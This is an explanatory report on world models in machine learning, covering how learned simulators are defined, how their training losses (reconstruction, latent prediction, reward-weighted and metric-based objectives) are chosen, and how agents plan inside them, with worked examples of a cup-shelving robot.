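# World models in machine learning: learned simulators and the objectives that designers give them

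## Agents, rewards and the definition of a world model

In machine learning, a world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. A robot's control software can use a good world model to try a movement in simulation before the arm makes it. Researchers have built such models for robots, cars, computer code and molecules, and recently for video worlds that a person can walk around in. A world model forecasts outcomes, but another part of the system, or a person, has to decide whether those outcomes are worth having.

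The terms for separating prediction from preference come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal. For a robot that must put a cup on a shelf, the agent is the control software, and the environment is everything the software acts on, including the robot's arm. The state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the cup's position and speed and how firmly the gripper holds it. The agent receives only partial observations of the state, such as camera frames and force-sensor readings. For example, a camera in front of the cup cannot show its back. The agent picks an action, such as closing the gripper or raising the arm two centimetres. The action changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

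World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, traces the technical meaning of "world model" to this loop. The loop's formal name is the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent can observe the full state, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process, for which definitions are easier to write.

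A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A reward function gives a number to each state and action; for the cup, it could give 1 at the moment the cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other moment. The return adds up the rewards along a whole trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from following the policy from that state. It is an average because the same actions can lead to different outcomes.

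The discount γ can decide which policy is best. Suppose a brisk policy gets the cup to the shelf in ten steps and breaks it one time in ten, while a careful policy takes twelve steps and breaks it one time in a hundred. With γ at 0.99, the value of the brisk policy from the start is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, about 0.81, and that of the careful policy is 0.99 × 0.99¹², about 0.88. With γ at 0.9, the brisk policy is better, with a value of about 0.31 against 0.28. Changing γ doesn't change how the kitchen or the cup behaves, so a perfect forecast of what each policy leads to would be the same in both cases.

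### The environment and the task

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s' | s, a), a reward function and a discount. One can divide these into the environment, which is the states, actions and transition rule, and the task, which is the reward function and discount.

The transition rule P gives the probability of each possible outcome of an action. If the robot opens its gripper while the cup hangs half over the edge of the shelf, P might give a probability of 0.7 that the cup stays and 0.3 that it falls. These probabilities are the same for an owner who wants the cup on the shelf, an owner who wants it in the dishwasher, and a product tester who wants it to shatter. Likewise, the reward rule for a shelved cup is the same whether the cup is wet or dry, although a wet cup changes the transitions and may well call for a different policy.

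The same cut runs through the notation in Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, a position paper from New York University. Yang writes the reward as R(s, g), where g stands for the task, and the transition as T(s, a), with no g in it. There can be many tasks and policies, Yang remarks, but only one world, under one set of physical laws. (Yang's own objective, incidentally, has no discount: it is the expected reward at the end of a fixed number of steps. That calls for a different reward for the cup, such as 1 if it is standing unbroken on the shelf at the last step and 0 if it is not. Given twelve steps or more, the careful policy then wins by 0.99 to 0.90.)

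The division between environment and task is a convention, and a slightly imprecise one, but a complete account of P still leaves the reward undetermined. Some researchers interpret the discount as the probability that the episode continues for another step, which would make it a fact about the environment; here it is treated as part of the task. Yang groups the starting state with the task, although the position of a cup is not really a preference. The task also isn't entirely independent of the environment, because a reward function can only refer to what the state description includes. If the description leaves out cracks, no reward over those states can penalise a cracked cup.

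### A narrow definition and a broad one

In the narrow sense, a world model is a learned approximation of P(s' | s, a), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Engineers fit it to records of states, actions and the states that followed, which need not include rewards. Since real agents seldom have access to the state, many systems use observations instead. The model Yang describes, for example, can take sequences of past camera images and upcoming actions and predict the images that follow. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of events. Google DeepMind uses the term similarly. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes world models as systems that simulate aspects of the world, so that agents can predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it.

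The idea of a world model is far older than video models. World Labs traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, and dates its arrival in neural networks to the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna let an agent learn from a model's predictions as well as from real experience, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a pair of recurrent neural networks, one to control the agent and one to model its surroundings. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber published *World Models*, in which an agent practised inside a learned version of a video game. Much of the current literature takes the term from that paper.

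The broad definition has some precedent, since Sutton's model predicted the reward along with the next state. Yang writes it as a triple, W = (T̂, R̂, Ĝ), where the hats mark estimates from data. T̂ is the transition model, R̂ is the reward model, and Ĝ models the distribution of realistic tasks and starting situations that an agent might face. Yang would also add a model of cost, so that an agent could weigh the time or computing power an action takes before committing to it.

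The broader definition has a practical purpose in the fields that concern Yang, where real actions are slow: a robot runs in real time, training a machine-learning model can take days, and validating a scientific result can take months. To practise in a learned simulator instead, an agent needs sensible tasks to attempt and a score for each attempt, as well as a prediction of what its actions will do. For computer code, the three parts would be realistic coding tasks, a prediction of how a program executes, and a prediction of its performance. For molecules, they would be the starting conditions of an experiment, the movement of the atoms, and a property such as formation energy. For a robot, they would be a scene with an instruction in words, the video that follows from the robot's actions, and a prediction of success or failure.

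It is reasonable to want one package that predicts both the world and the reward, but the two parts are easy to separate. In the robotics work that Yang describes, a video model predicts what the camera would show, and a separate vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) often rates the resulting clip. An engineer could replace the rater with one that scores smashed cups highest, without changing the video. From here on, this report therefore uses "world model" in the narrow sense, which excludes reward, and calls a learned predictor of reward a "reward model", even where the two share a network. Under the broad sense, a world model has an objective by definition, which makes it hard even to ask who chose that objective.

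Several related things are often called world models. One is a hand-written simulator, such as the physics engine in a computer game. Like a learned world model, it computes the next state from the current state and an action, but engineers wrote its rules instead of fitting them to data. Its errors come from what the engineers left out or got wrong. Yang points to the "sim-to-real" gap, in which policies trained in such simulators tend to do worse on real hardware, where surfaces look different and objects move differently. A learned model can narrow this gap if its training recordings are good, but poor recordings can give it a gap of its own.

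A policy takes the same state as a world model does, but it outputs an action. The cup robot's policy might output "raise the arm" without predicting what will happen to the cup, and many capable robots work this way.

A static representation, such as a 3D scan of the kitchen or the compressed code that a neural network computes from a photograph, describes where the cup stands but does not take an action such as "push" as input. Marble, the World Labs product, shows how close such a representation can come to a world model. It takes text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch and produces a scene that people can explore, along with collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine can use. The scene is learned, but the physics engine computes how a cup in it falls.

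World models are hardest to distinguish from video generators. A plain video generator turns the sentence "a robot puts a cup on a shelf" into a plausible clip. It represents the passage of time, but it has no input through which an agent could stop the arm halfway and get a different continuation. A video generator becomes a world model when designers add such an input and train the network on recordings of actions and their effects.

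### Renderers, simulators, planners, and the case of Genie 4

World Labs classifies world models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to view. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that withstand inspection and that other programs can compute with. A planner outputs actions, and it is the only one of the three that takes a goal as input alongside the observation.

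The three kinds of model in the World Labs essay fit the distinction between environment and task fairly well. Renderers and simulators that respond to actions model the environment, while planners also need a task. World Labs counts vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, as planners, whereas most of them are policies in the terms used here. World Labs also argues that the three kinds are merging, because the same knowledge of a cup would let one model draw it from any angle, simulate a push, and plan how a hand could pick it up. That is plausible for the geometry and physics, but the plan also depends on someone wanting the cup picked up. World Labs closes by describing the field's bet that "a sufficiently rich model of the world is all that any agent needs". This omits the goal, which World Labs' own account treats as an input to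 planners.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a real-time interactive simulation with sound, improved physics and natural human motion (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan have had access since 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). A user describes a place, moves through it with keyboard and mouse, and can type further instructions to change the weather or add a character, who may then talk. Before this release, World Labs classed the previous version, Genie 3, as a renderer. Genie 4 is also a renderer, since it still outputs pictures, now with sound. It is also a world model in the narrow sense, because its output depends on what the user does.

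A world model can generate what looks like a task without defining a reward. For example, one sample prompt on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page is for a ski run with coin-like targets to collect. A coin drawn on the snow is part of the observation, and it becomes a reward only when a separate rule assigns a number for reaching it.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent for 3D virtual settings, by giving SIMA a goal in each generated world. SIMA sent navigation actions to Genie 3, which, they wrote, "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the actions alone. For Genie 4, the evidence is how work is divided between it and Gemini. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a task into steps and checks whether each step succeeded. Mynavi News adds that it judges success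 from the generated images and revises the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, in which a simulated Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, played checkers, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes the plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. In the guided set-up, then, Gemini handles both the goal and the check on whether the robot met it.

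A motor command specifies what the arm attempts, but a caption can specify what happens. Given the caption "the robot sets the cup on the shelf", a model that follows its captions closely will tend to show a cup on a shelf, even if a real gripper would have dropped it. The desired outcome has then influenced the simulated transitions, so the simulation is a less accurate guide to P than it looks. This is an inference from the set-up that nobody has measured in Genie 4, but it matters because Google DeepMind wants to try out robots in simulation first.

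Whether a world model has a goal therefore depends on which components the term covers. Genie 4 shows no sign of a reward by itself, but with Gemini attached, the system has a goal, a list of steps and a judge. The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind calling "hybrid world models", which combine the reasoning of language models with pixel-level simulation, a promising path. If the name catches on, more products called world models will include a task, though the task will still come from the language model, as it does here with Gemini.

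Genie 4 is also limited as a predictor. Google DeepMind warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, especially in long runs, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. Interactions among several agents remain a research problem, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Reported session lengths differ. Google DeepMind gives a few minutes of continuous interaction, The Indian Express up to two minutes of consistent scenery, and Mynavi News, citing the official model page, about one minute of continuous control. Drift would be the worst of these limits for the cup robot. The camera could turn to the shelf and back, and the cup would be somewhere else on the table although no action had moved it. This is an error in the transitions, so rewriting the reward would not correct it.

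## How the model's own training target is chosen

Training can't remove all of a world model's errors, and the prediction loss, the quantity that training minimises, determines which errors count most. Suppose two models predict how a kitchen will look in one second. One puts a cup in the right place but makes the wall slightly too dark, while the other gets the wall right but leaves out the cup. Either model could score better, depending on the loss. Engineers often choose the loss before a robot has any task, and that choice determines what the model keeps when it can't represent everything.

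### Reconstructing the observation

A natural choice is to have the model reconstruct the camera's images and to measure the error. Dreamer, a family of agents that train inside their own world models, works this way. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

The world model in DreamerV3 is a recurrent state-space model. At each step an encoder compresses the image x into a short code z. A recurrent network computes a memory h from the previous memory, code and action, and h and z together make up the latent state. A dynamics predictor estimates the code from h alone, before the image arrives, so the model can run on without a camera. Three more networks work from the latent state: a decoder redraws the image, a reward predictor estimates the reward r, and a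 continue predictor estimates c, whether the episode goes on. Training minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(z | h, x)) ‖ p(z | h)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ sg(p(z | h))])

The terms in L_pred are small when the model gave a high probability to the image, reward and continuation that occurred. For images, the term amounts to the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes given the image, and p is the dynamics predictor's distribution without it, so the divergence is zero when seeing the image doesn't change the distribution. The operator sg stops gradients from passing through whatever it encloses. L_dyn therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder,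 while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

An encoder could minimize the KL terms alone by giving every image the same code. The predictor would then never be wrong, but the code would contain no information about the image. The decoder prevents this because it can't reconstruct the image from such a code. As a further safeguard, Hafner and colleagues switch off each KL term when it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on L_pred.

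"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" reports tests of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks in which either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors were blocked from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, probably in part because images provide much more to learn from than rewards do. A camera supplies thousands of numbers to predict at every step, while a robot rewarded only for shelving a cup records nothing but zero rewards until it first succeeds.

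All those numbers count equally, so a small object has little effect on the loss. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a ball two pixels wide and two high accounts for 12. If the ball is white (1) on black (0), leaving it out adds 12 to the squared error, and so does making the rest of the picture about 3% too bright. Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds 24, because the pixels are wrong both where the ball should be and where it was drawn. If the model's best guess of the position has less than a 50% chance of being right, omitting the ball therefore gives a lower average loss than drawing it there, and drawing a faint smear across the likely positions gives a lower one still. Dreamer's random codes reduce this problem, since the model can sample one position and draw the ball there, but the ball's share of the loss stays tiny. *TaskSense* (2026) argues more generally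 that decisions usually depend on a small fraction of the image, and that agents do worse when the objects that matter occupy few pixels.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether the ball goes missing. Pong, a video game with two paddles and a ball, is scored from −21 to 21. They reproduced five agents, froze each agent's world model and let an independently trained player act inside it. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and the score of STORM, another of the agents, fell from 18.7 to −21. Four of the agents showed the same kind of drop in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

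To test whether the ball's small share of the loss caused the problem, Lu and colleagues added a second reconstruction term, the average squared error over the ball's pixels alone. They trained all five models with and without it on the same 100,000 recorded steps, then trained policies on the images that the frozen models produced. The extra term raised the real score by 5.8 points for DreamerV3 and by 8.6 to 12 points for three other models. It did not help STORM, whose main fault was a poor response to actions. The loss was only part of the problem, since the best average score was still −1. Lu and colleagues suggest that another cause is normal training, in which fresh experience keeps correcting the model near the current policy, so the model never has to be reliable on its own. The extra term also required knowledge of the task, because someone had to specify that the ball matters.

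Small objects vanish from other models too. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of intuitive physics, a ball fades from the frames reconstructed by NVIDIA's Cosmos model while the ball is still visible in the original video. The paper speculates that the ball's size may be the cause.

### Predicting the latent state

If redrawing the wallpaper wastes effort, one can drop the decoder and compare latent states. This is the idea of a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 and which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *World Models*, describe as an alternative to purely generative models. An encoder turns the present image into a latent state s and the next image into s'. A predictor takes s and the action and outputs an estimate ŝ'. In its simplest form the loss is

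L = ‖ŝ' − s'‖²

This objective allows the latent state to omit the wallpaper, but unfortunately it also allows it to omit the cup. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the predictor can output that vector every time, and the loss is zero whether the cup is on the shelf or in pieces. Researchers call this representational collapse. Dreamer's KL terms have the same useless minimum, but Dreamer has a decoder that excludes it and this model does not.

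One remedy is to control how the target changes during training. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, hides parts of a clip and predicts their latent states. A second encoder produces the targets. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's, and no gradient passes into it, so training can't reduce the loss by pulling the target directly towards the prediction. An encoder that gave the same output for every input would still have zero loss, but in practice training tends not to produce one.

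VICReg, a method from image recognition, instead discourages collapse with two penalties. One applies when any component of the latent state varies too little across a batch of images, and the other when two components duplicate each other. A constant encoder produces no variation, so it receives the first penalty in full. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists variants of Dreamer that replace reconstruction with VICReg or with self-prediction. TaskSense keeps reconstruction but limits it to regions that the model attends to, which creates a new way to collapse, by attending to nothing. To prevent this, it also trains the model to infer which action led from one state to the next, which the model can't do from empty states.

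Recent work replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with other objectives. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes reconstruction and trains the memory h to predict the next continuous representation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3's reconstruction with two decoder-free versions of Dreamer. R2-Dreamer aligns the latent state with the encoder's output for the current image, while NE-Dreamer predicts one step ahead. Each version also has its own extra networks and loss scales, so if one performed better, the comparison would not show that its loss was the reason.

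Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps the right information. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) measures how long video networks retain a ball that has gone out of sight, with a reading of 1 if the ball still registers as present and 0 if not. For VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, a ball 32 pixels wide gave successive readings of 1.00, 0.93, 0.13 and 0. A 16-pixel ball started at 0.40, and smaller balls never registered. V-JEPA 2, which predicts latent states, fell from 0.83 to 0.05 in a single step, but its readings stayed at 0.73 or above when the training masks covered only part of the clip's duration. Predicting latent states instead of pixels was evidently not enough to retain the ball, and the choice of what to hide during training seems to have mattered a good deal.

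### When a lower loss gives worse behaviour

Reconstruction and latent prediction both rest on a hope that better predictions will lead to better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this hope on models that predict physical states instead of images. They wrote the two optimisations side by side:

Training: choose the model parameters θ that maximise Σ log p_θ(s' | s, a)

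Control: choose the actions that maximise the expected value of Σ r(s, a)

The reward r appears only in the second line, so training does not distinguish errors that ruin the task from errors that don't matter. Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch".

Researchers trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert behaviour, models that assigned a higher likelihood to the data tended to earn more reward. On data that represented the full range of states, there was no clear relation between likelihood and reward. In cartpole, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from when validation loss was lowest.

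Lambert and colleagues gave a clearer example by deliberately attacking a cartpole model with which the controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and added a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked much as before except around one moment, when a small change in the model changed the controller's choice. The attack shows that such models exist, but the large collections of models are better evidence that ordinary training finds them.

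For the cup robot, a model's average accuracy over all recorded motion could be excellent while its predictions for the last centimetre above the shelf are wrong. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training examples near the best trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which is usually what the model is meant to help find.

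The problem persists in later models. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the two objectives as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable" and argues that the mismatch is often tolerable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

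### Letting the reward shape the model

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to train the model only on what planning needs. Many planning methods rest on the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s')]

The average runs over the actions a that policy π would choose and the states s' that could result. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies π and functions v if they produce the same updates.

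Suppose that when the gripper opens, the cup hanging half over the edge stays put with probability 0.7, shatters on the floor with probability 0.2 and lands unbroken with probability 0.1. A model wrongly predicts 0.7, 0 and 0.3 for these outcomes. The owner assigns a value of 1 to a cup on the shelf and 0 to a cup on the floor, broken or not. With γ at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the real transitions and the model both give a value update of 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.693, so the model's error does not matter for the owner's purposes. The product tester assigns 1 to a shattered cup and 0 to everything else, so the true update is 0.198 and the model's is 0.

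Value equivalence lets a network of limited size leave out details that don't matter to the task, such as how a cup breaks. However, the guarantee covers only the chosen policies and functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as the ability to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task of interest, but the next task may depend on those aspects. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a model with the true transitions qualifies.

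Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the successes that their principle explains. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules to plan with. Its model encodes the present position as a latent state and applies K actions to it in turn. After each action it predicts a reward r̂, a value v̂ and a set of move probabilities p̂. The loss adds up the errors:

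L = Σ over k = 0…K of [ℓ(r̂_k, r_t+k) + ℓ(v̂_k, G_t+k) + ℓ(p̂_k, π_t+k)] + a penalty on large weights

Here r is the reward the game actually gave, and G is a target for the value, such as the final result of a chess game. The probabilities π come from a tree search that uses the model to compare moves. There is no term for the board or the screen. Ma and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, describe MuZero as learning from rewards, values and policies without reconstructing observations.

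In MuZero, the reward shapes the learned transitions. An error in a predicted reward changes the weights that compute the next latent state from the current one, and two positions that lead to the same rewards, values and moves may end up with the same latent state even if they look different. This weakens a common argument for world models. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) states that a model separates the dynamics from the task, so one can redefine the reward without relearning the dynamics. That is reasonable for a model trained on observations alone, but a value-equivalent model such as MuZero's may have discarded information that a new reward would depend on.

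Rewards can also be too scarce to learn from. Before the cup robot first succeeds, every recorded reward is 0, so a model that predicts 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, tested the ground between reconstruction and reward prediction. They started from DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, whose loss has an observation term, a reward term and a dynamics term:

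L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

Designers usually set all three loss weights to about 1. Ma and colleagues found that the reward loss L_r was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss L_o, which sums errors over every value in the image, while L_r measures the error in a single number. They tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robot tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering). Raising the weight let the agents learn from much less experience. Removing the observation loss gave worse and more erratic results.

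To see what had changed, the researchers trained models on a fixed record of 250,000 steps of the lever task. With a reward weight of 1, the model predicted that the lever moved with the arm, although the arm had not lifted it. A weight of 100 corrected this error. The latent states of the models trained with the higher weight also gave better estimates of the relevant objects' positions. In this case, giving the reward more weight improved the model's predictions of the transitions that mattered.

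HarmonyDream sets the weights of its loss terms automatically. For each term with loss L, it minimises L/σ + log σ, where σ is learned and 1/σ is the term's weight. The minimum is at σ = L, so each weighted loss equals 1. A reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, which can destabilise training, so the final version replaces log σ with log(1 + σ), which lowers the weight to about 9.5.

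On two hard robot tasks that DreamerV2 failed to learn, pushing an object and assembling parts, the new weighting reached success rates of over 75% and 90%. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, it raised DreamerV3's average from 108% of human performance to 136.5%. The score on Breakout, which has a small ball, rose from 24 to 53, but the score on Frostbite fell from 939 to 679. The Pong score rose only from 18 to 19 because this run of DreamerV3 already played it well. The run by Lu and colleagues scored −5.5 on Pong, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Ma and colleagues expect little gain where the picture is clean and the target is large, and they found little in tests on such benchmarks.

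### Training on the metric itself

Engineers can also change how they score predictions without using the agent's reward. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with models trained to maximise likelihood, the probability they give to the recorded next state. They then had each model make several predictions for the same situation, scored each against what happened, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring predictions more likely. The "reward" here measures how accurate the model's predictions are, not how good an outcome is for an agent.

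The first test used 76,369 transitions from 31 text games, with 2,954 held out. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted the complete next state correctly in 32.9% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and in 57.0% after training on exact correctness. Most of that gain came from actions that changed nothing, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 73.6%. For actions that did change the state, which are the cases where a planner most needs a prediction, accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 33.1%.

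Wu and colleagues used F1 to score a model's predictions of how web pages would change. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model found. The score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. The better predictions also helped a web agent that used the model to compare actions, though its success rate rose proportionally less, from 12.1% to 14.3%.

The robot experiment used 87,212 recorded trajectories. Roughly a fifth of the symbols that encode a video frame stay the same in the next one, so a model can easily achieve a high likelihood by copying, and the original model repeated frames in 48.6% of its longer predictions. Training on the visible difference between predicted and real frames cut this to 9.9%. It also reduced LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, from 14.8 to 13.4 within a few hundred steps, while another 150,000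 steps of likelihood training had only reduced it to 14.5. Wu and colleagues also trained five versions of the model, each on a different image metric, and each version generally did best on its own metric. They concede that none of these metrics fully captures what users want, such as respect for physical rules.

Scoring single predictions has another drawback when outcomes are uncertain. If the cup on the edge stays with probability 0.7, a model that samples "stays" and "falls" in the true proportions is exactly right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always predicts "stays" is right 70% of the time. Training on likelihood therefore rewards the true proportions, but training on exact correctness rewards the constant answer. This is a calculation about the objective, not a measurement of these models, and Wu and colleagues limit the effect by penalising the model for moving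 far from the original. Still, one of their results is consistent with it. The trained video model made better single predictions than the original, but with 100 attempts at each clip, the original model's best attempt was closer to the real video.

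## How an agent tests actions inside the model

An agent with a world model still needs a method for choosing which actions to try in it and for using the predictions. In decision-time planning, the agent runs candidate actions through the model before each move and takes the one with the best predicted return. In training in imagination, also called background planning, the agent learns a policy from simulated experience beforehand and can then act without running the model.

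### One decision by the cup robot

Suppose the cup is full and stands on a table that is level with the shelf. The robot can push the cup across, grasp and lift it, or wait. Its world model predicts how many steps each action takes and how likely each outcome is:

| Action | Steps | Cup on the shelf | Spill | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grasp and lift | 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
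| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owner's reward function gives +10 for a cup on the shelf, −20 for a spill and −1 for every step, with no discount. To find the expected return of an action, the robot multiplies each prediction by the matching reward and adds up the products:

Push: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) + 1 × (−1) = −2

Grasp and lift: 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) + 2 × (−1) = 5

Wait: 1 × (−1) = −1

The robot therefore grasps the cup. In each product, the first number comes from the world model and the second from the reward function, so a different reward function could change the robot's choice without changing the table.

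This calculation stops after one attempt, but a robot whose grasp has no effect could try again. If V is the expected return of repeating the grasp until it has an effect, then V = 5 + 0.15V, so V is about 5.9. Pushing once, and then grasping if the push has no effect, gives −2 + 0.2 × 5.9, or about −0.8. Waiting one step and then grasping gives 4.9. Grasping at once is still best, but the return for waiting has risen from −1 to 4.9 because the calculation now includes what the robot does next. A planner can misjudge an action badly if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

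### Sampling and refining a plan

Real robot arms usually take numerical commands rather than choosing among three named actions. If an arm has seven joints and each needs a command at every step, a ten-step plan consists of 70 numbers. The simplest way to find a good plan is random shooting, in which the planner draws many random sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the sequence with the highest total. However, most random sequences move the arm aimlessly.

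The cross-entropy method uses the better action sequences, or plans, to choose which ones to try next. It starts with a normal distribution over plans, with a mean and a spread for each number in the plan. The planner samples plans from this distribution, scores them in the model, keeps the best few and fits a new mean and spread to those. After several rounds, the samples cluster around a plan that scores well.

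Suppose the whole plan is one number, the length of a push in centimetres. In the first round, the planner samples five pushes from a distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and gets 4, 8, 11, 13 and 19. The model predicts that the two shortest pushes leave the cup on the table, the longest knocks it against the wall, and the other two put it on the shelf. The planner keeps those two, 11 and 13. Their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 1, so the next round samples pushes close to 12. The method needs only a score for each plan, so it works even with a yes-or-no reward that doesn't indicate how to improve the plan.

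The planner normally carries out only the first action of the winning plan. It then takes a new camera image and plans again from there. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control. Each real image replaces a predicted one, which keeps the model's errors from accumulating over the whole task. To account for rewards beyond the end of the plan, the planner can add an estimate V̂ of the value of the last predicted state:

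score = average of [r₀ + r₁ + … + r_d + V̂(s_d+1)]

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, combined the cross-entropy method with this kind of replanning in a learned latent space. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, also plans this way.

Even with a perfect model, the planner can choose badly because it fixes all the actions in a sequence before it knows which states they will lead to. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent chooses between going up and going down, twice in a row. Going down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever the agent does next. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Any fixed plan that begins with "up" is therefore worth 15 on average, so the planner goes down for 20. An agent that could see its state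 before choosing its second action would go up first and get 30 every time. Replanning after the first action doesn't help, because that action was the mistake. The problem disappears if the environment is deterministic, since the agent then knows in advance where it will be.

### Tree search inside a learned model

A tree search can take such later choices into account. It starts from the current state and adds a branch for each action, then for each outcome of that action, and repeats this at each step. If every state allows three actions and every action has three possible outcomes, there are 9⁵, or 59,049, paths over five steps and about 3.5 billion over ten, so a complete search is rarely practical.

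Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. It runs many simulations from the present state. At each point it tries every action once, and after that it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return found so far after taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search took a there, and c sets the strength of the second term, which favours actions with few trials.

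Suppose the cup robot's search has run 100 simulations, 75 of grasping, 20 of pushing and 5 of waiting, and the average returns match those worked out above for a single attempt. With c = 10, grasping scores about 7.5, pushing 2.8 and waiting 8.6, so the search tries waiting next, even though its average return is only −1. Favoring rarely tried actions protects the robot against bad luck in early samples. If the first simulated grasp had ended in a spill, the return would have been −22, and a search that followed averages alone might never have tried grasping again.

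In MuZero, this search runs inside the learned model, with the latent state of the present position as the root of the tree. The search moves down the tree, and when it reaches an action it has not yet explored, the model computes the next latent state and the reward. A network also estimates the value v of the new state, which saves the search from playing the game to its end, and gives a probability P to each possible next move. MuZero uses these probabilities in its selection rule, where they replace the logarithm:

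Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Moves that look good to the network therefore get attention early. After each simulation, the search passes the result back up the tree. An action that earned r and led to a state of value v has a return of u = r + γv, and the search updates the running average:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + [u − Q(s, a)] / N(s, a)

When the simulations finish, MuZero uses the share of visits to each move at the root as the improved policy. In the cup example, this would give grasping a probability of 0.75. MuZero then trains its network to predict these shares, so that the next search starts with a better policy.

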